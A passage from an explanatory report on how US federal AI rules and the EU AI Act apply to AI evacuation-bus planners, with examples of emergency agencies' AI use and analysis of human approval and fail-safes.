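The main document for US federal agencies is the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, which replaced a Biden administration memorandum in April 2025. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, March 2026) describes the risk practices in both memoranda as conditions that agencies must meet before using AI. An agency should check for later changes before relying on the 2025 text.

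The memorandum applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that AI is high-impact if it performs safety-critical functions of emergency services or of systems that control physical transit. A bus router would almost certainly qualify. An agency can document why a particular use is not high-impact but, much as in the EU, human oversight alone does not determine whether it is.

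Before using a high-impact system, the agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the vendor keeps the code secret, the agency can submit test cases and examine the results. The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with its existing process. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and a named person signs to accept the risk.

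Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it for unforeseen circumstances and for changes in the system or its surroundings. Operators need regular training. The system must have a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable" and consistent with existing agency practices. For the bus, the fail-safe could be the fallback plan. When appropriate, people affected by a decision must also have access to timely human review. Someone waiting at a pickup point that the plan leaves out would need that review within minutes, for example through a staffed phone line.

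Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and must safely stop any high-impact use of AI that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously obstruct critical operations, but must report the waiver and recertify it every year. Small, short pilot programmes approved by the officer are exempt, but must still follow the practices where practicable. A planner's first use in a real evacuation could qualify as a pilot, so the formal requirements could be weakest when the agency has the least experience with the planner.

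The memorandum's definition of AI also excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. It would exclude the London Ambulance Service's failed 1992 dispatch program, which followed a fixed rule, so an agency should test rule-based dispatchers as carefully as AI systems.

### State and local authorities

M-25-21 covers federal executive agencies and the systems that others develop or operate for them. It does not bind state, county or city governments, which run most evacuations in the United States. Those governments must follow state and local law, which varies, and their own contracts. A county can still copy the memorandum's requirements into a contract, including the independent review and the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

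In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act applies directly in every member state, so a town that uses a high-risk planner has duties under the same law as a national ministry. A town that has such a planner built and puts it into service under its own name also takes on the provider's duties.

### Limits that the rules leave open

Neither the AI Act nor M-25-21 sets a permitted rate of late returns, a maximum time for replanning or a minimum number of tests with closed roads. Both also cover medical software and hiring tools, so a single number for all uses would make little sense.

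The gap is smaller in the EU, because the provider must choose thresholds before testing, and a regulator can object that they do not suit the purpose. But one provider could allow one late return in 1,000 missions while another could allow one in 100, and each could argue that its limit is appropriate. Future standards might narrow that choice. Under M-25-21, an agency must test but need not choose a numerical threshold.

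A vendor could therefore meet the general duties without testing a closure behind the bus, if nobody identified it as a risk. The authority should specify that test itself, along with the longest acceptable delay between a closure and the driver's new instruction. It needs the same information for a safety case.

### What emergency agencies use AI for

The best-documented use is detection. CAL FIRE, California's state fire agency, reports in *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion* that more than 1,300 AI-enabled cameras have alerted it to 3,600 fires, over half of them before anyone called 911. This is the agency's own figure, and it does not include false alarms. An earlier alert can help an evacuation more than a better route, because it can give buses time to finish before roads close.

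CAL FIRE also uses AI to map buildings, the cleared space around them and evacuation routes across 31 million acres, according to FireRescue1's *CAL FIRE turns to AI mapping to sharpen wildfire planning* (2026). Such a map can supply a planner with data, but mapping a route is a different task from assigning a bus to it.

In an interview for *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026), Jason Fallon of the US Wildland Fire Service listed monitoring, detection and information sharing as current federal uses of AI. AI also helps staff sort satellite data. A program that recommends where to send crews when several fires burn at once is still at the research stage, and Fallon said it was not yet clear how much such work would help. *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response* (Hossain, 2026) reports that federal agencies already map fires with drones,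 while researchers are still testing AI forecasts of fire and smoke.

Texas A&M University's CLARKE system uses AI to rate the damage to individual buildings after a disaster. *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (Texas A&M Stories, 2026) reports that users from 63 agencies have trained on the system. That figure comes from the university that promotes CLARKE, and training is weaker evidence of adoption than use in a disaster.

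None of these accounts describes an authority that routes buses or evacuees with a learned planner. Some authorities may still do so, since a county could buy one without announcing it. The yearly inventories of AI uses that federal agencies must publish are a better source than news reports, but they don't cover counties and cities.

Some evacuation planners are research projects, such as NIST's Safe Step for buildings. *Can AI Agents Help Los Angeles Evacuate Faster During Wildfires?* (Tang, 2026) describes EVAC-AI, a four-year project at the University of Southern California. Its researchers plan to combine fire forecasts with traffic data, update road conditions every five minutes, stagger evacuation messages and send self-driving cars to people who need transport. Five-minute updates would be quick for a whole city but could be too slow for a bus with only three minutes to spare.

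The project also plans a constraint that guarantees coverage for households without a car, which a planner might otherwise leave behind to increase its total. But because the constraint makes some pickups compulsory, it needs enough vehicles or a rule for shortages.

The model also needs data on which households have no car. Fallon gives this as an example of what a model might miss, because "it only knows what we can provide to it." EVAC-AI's planned app would let residents report that they have no vehicle, but some of the people who most need a bus may not have a smartphone or a working connection.

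### What human approval is worth

Fallon says that fire officials remain in control of strategy and action. Applying that principle to a bus planner requires a list of who may accept, change or stop a plan. An emergency manager could set the limits and approve the fallback plan in advance. During the operation, a dispatcher could accept or change a plan, as long as every changed plan goes through the plan checker again. Both the dispatcher and the driver should be able to stop a trip.

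Neither the AI Act nor M-25-21 requires a person to approve every instruction from a bus planner. The Office of Management and Budget gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act too quickly for waiting for approval to be practicable. The agency must still decide who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it.

Waiting for approval can make a plan miss its deadline. The second trip in the worked example, to C and back, has three spare minutes, so if a dispatcher takes four minutes to approve it, the bus returns at minute 61, one minute late. The checker should include the approval time or test the plan again just before the bus leaves. Better still, the dispatcher can approve the trip to C during the 15-minute drive from B to the shelter, and look at it again only if something changes.

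The number of decisions also makes it hard for a dispatcher to review each one. In Lischka and Kulcsár's test with varying travel times, one bus makes roughly 40 to 50 short drives an hour, so a dispatcher who approved each drive would have 72 to 90 seconds per decision. With ten buses, that would fall to 7 to 9 seconds, and the dispatcher would approve most drives by reflex. Approving whole round trips, and after that only important changes, would leave more time for each decision.

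A dispatcher who only repeats the checker's arithmetic adds little, even with plenty of time. Approval is useful mainly because the dispatcher may know things the software does not. If the bridge between A and B has collapsed but is still on the map, a dispatcher who has heard about it can reject the plan in seconds, but one who has not could study the plan for an hour without finding the error. The screen should therefore list the roads the plan depends on and the age of the latest report about each.

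The authority also has to decide what the bus should do if nobody answers a request for approval. The safe default at the shelter is to stay there, but waiting on the road can make things worse. If the main road closes while the bus is at C, waiting four minutes for approval would delay its return from minute 65 to minute 69. The default on the road should therefore be the quickest open route home, which the emergency manager can approve in advance.

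A driver who sees fire across the road knows more about that road than the control room does and should be free to turn round without asking. The driver should then report the closure as soon as it is safe, because the planner may be about to send another bus the same way.
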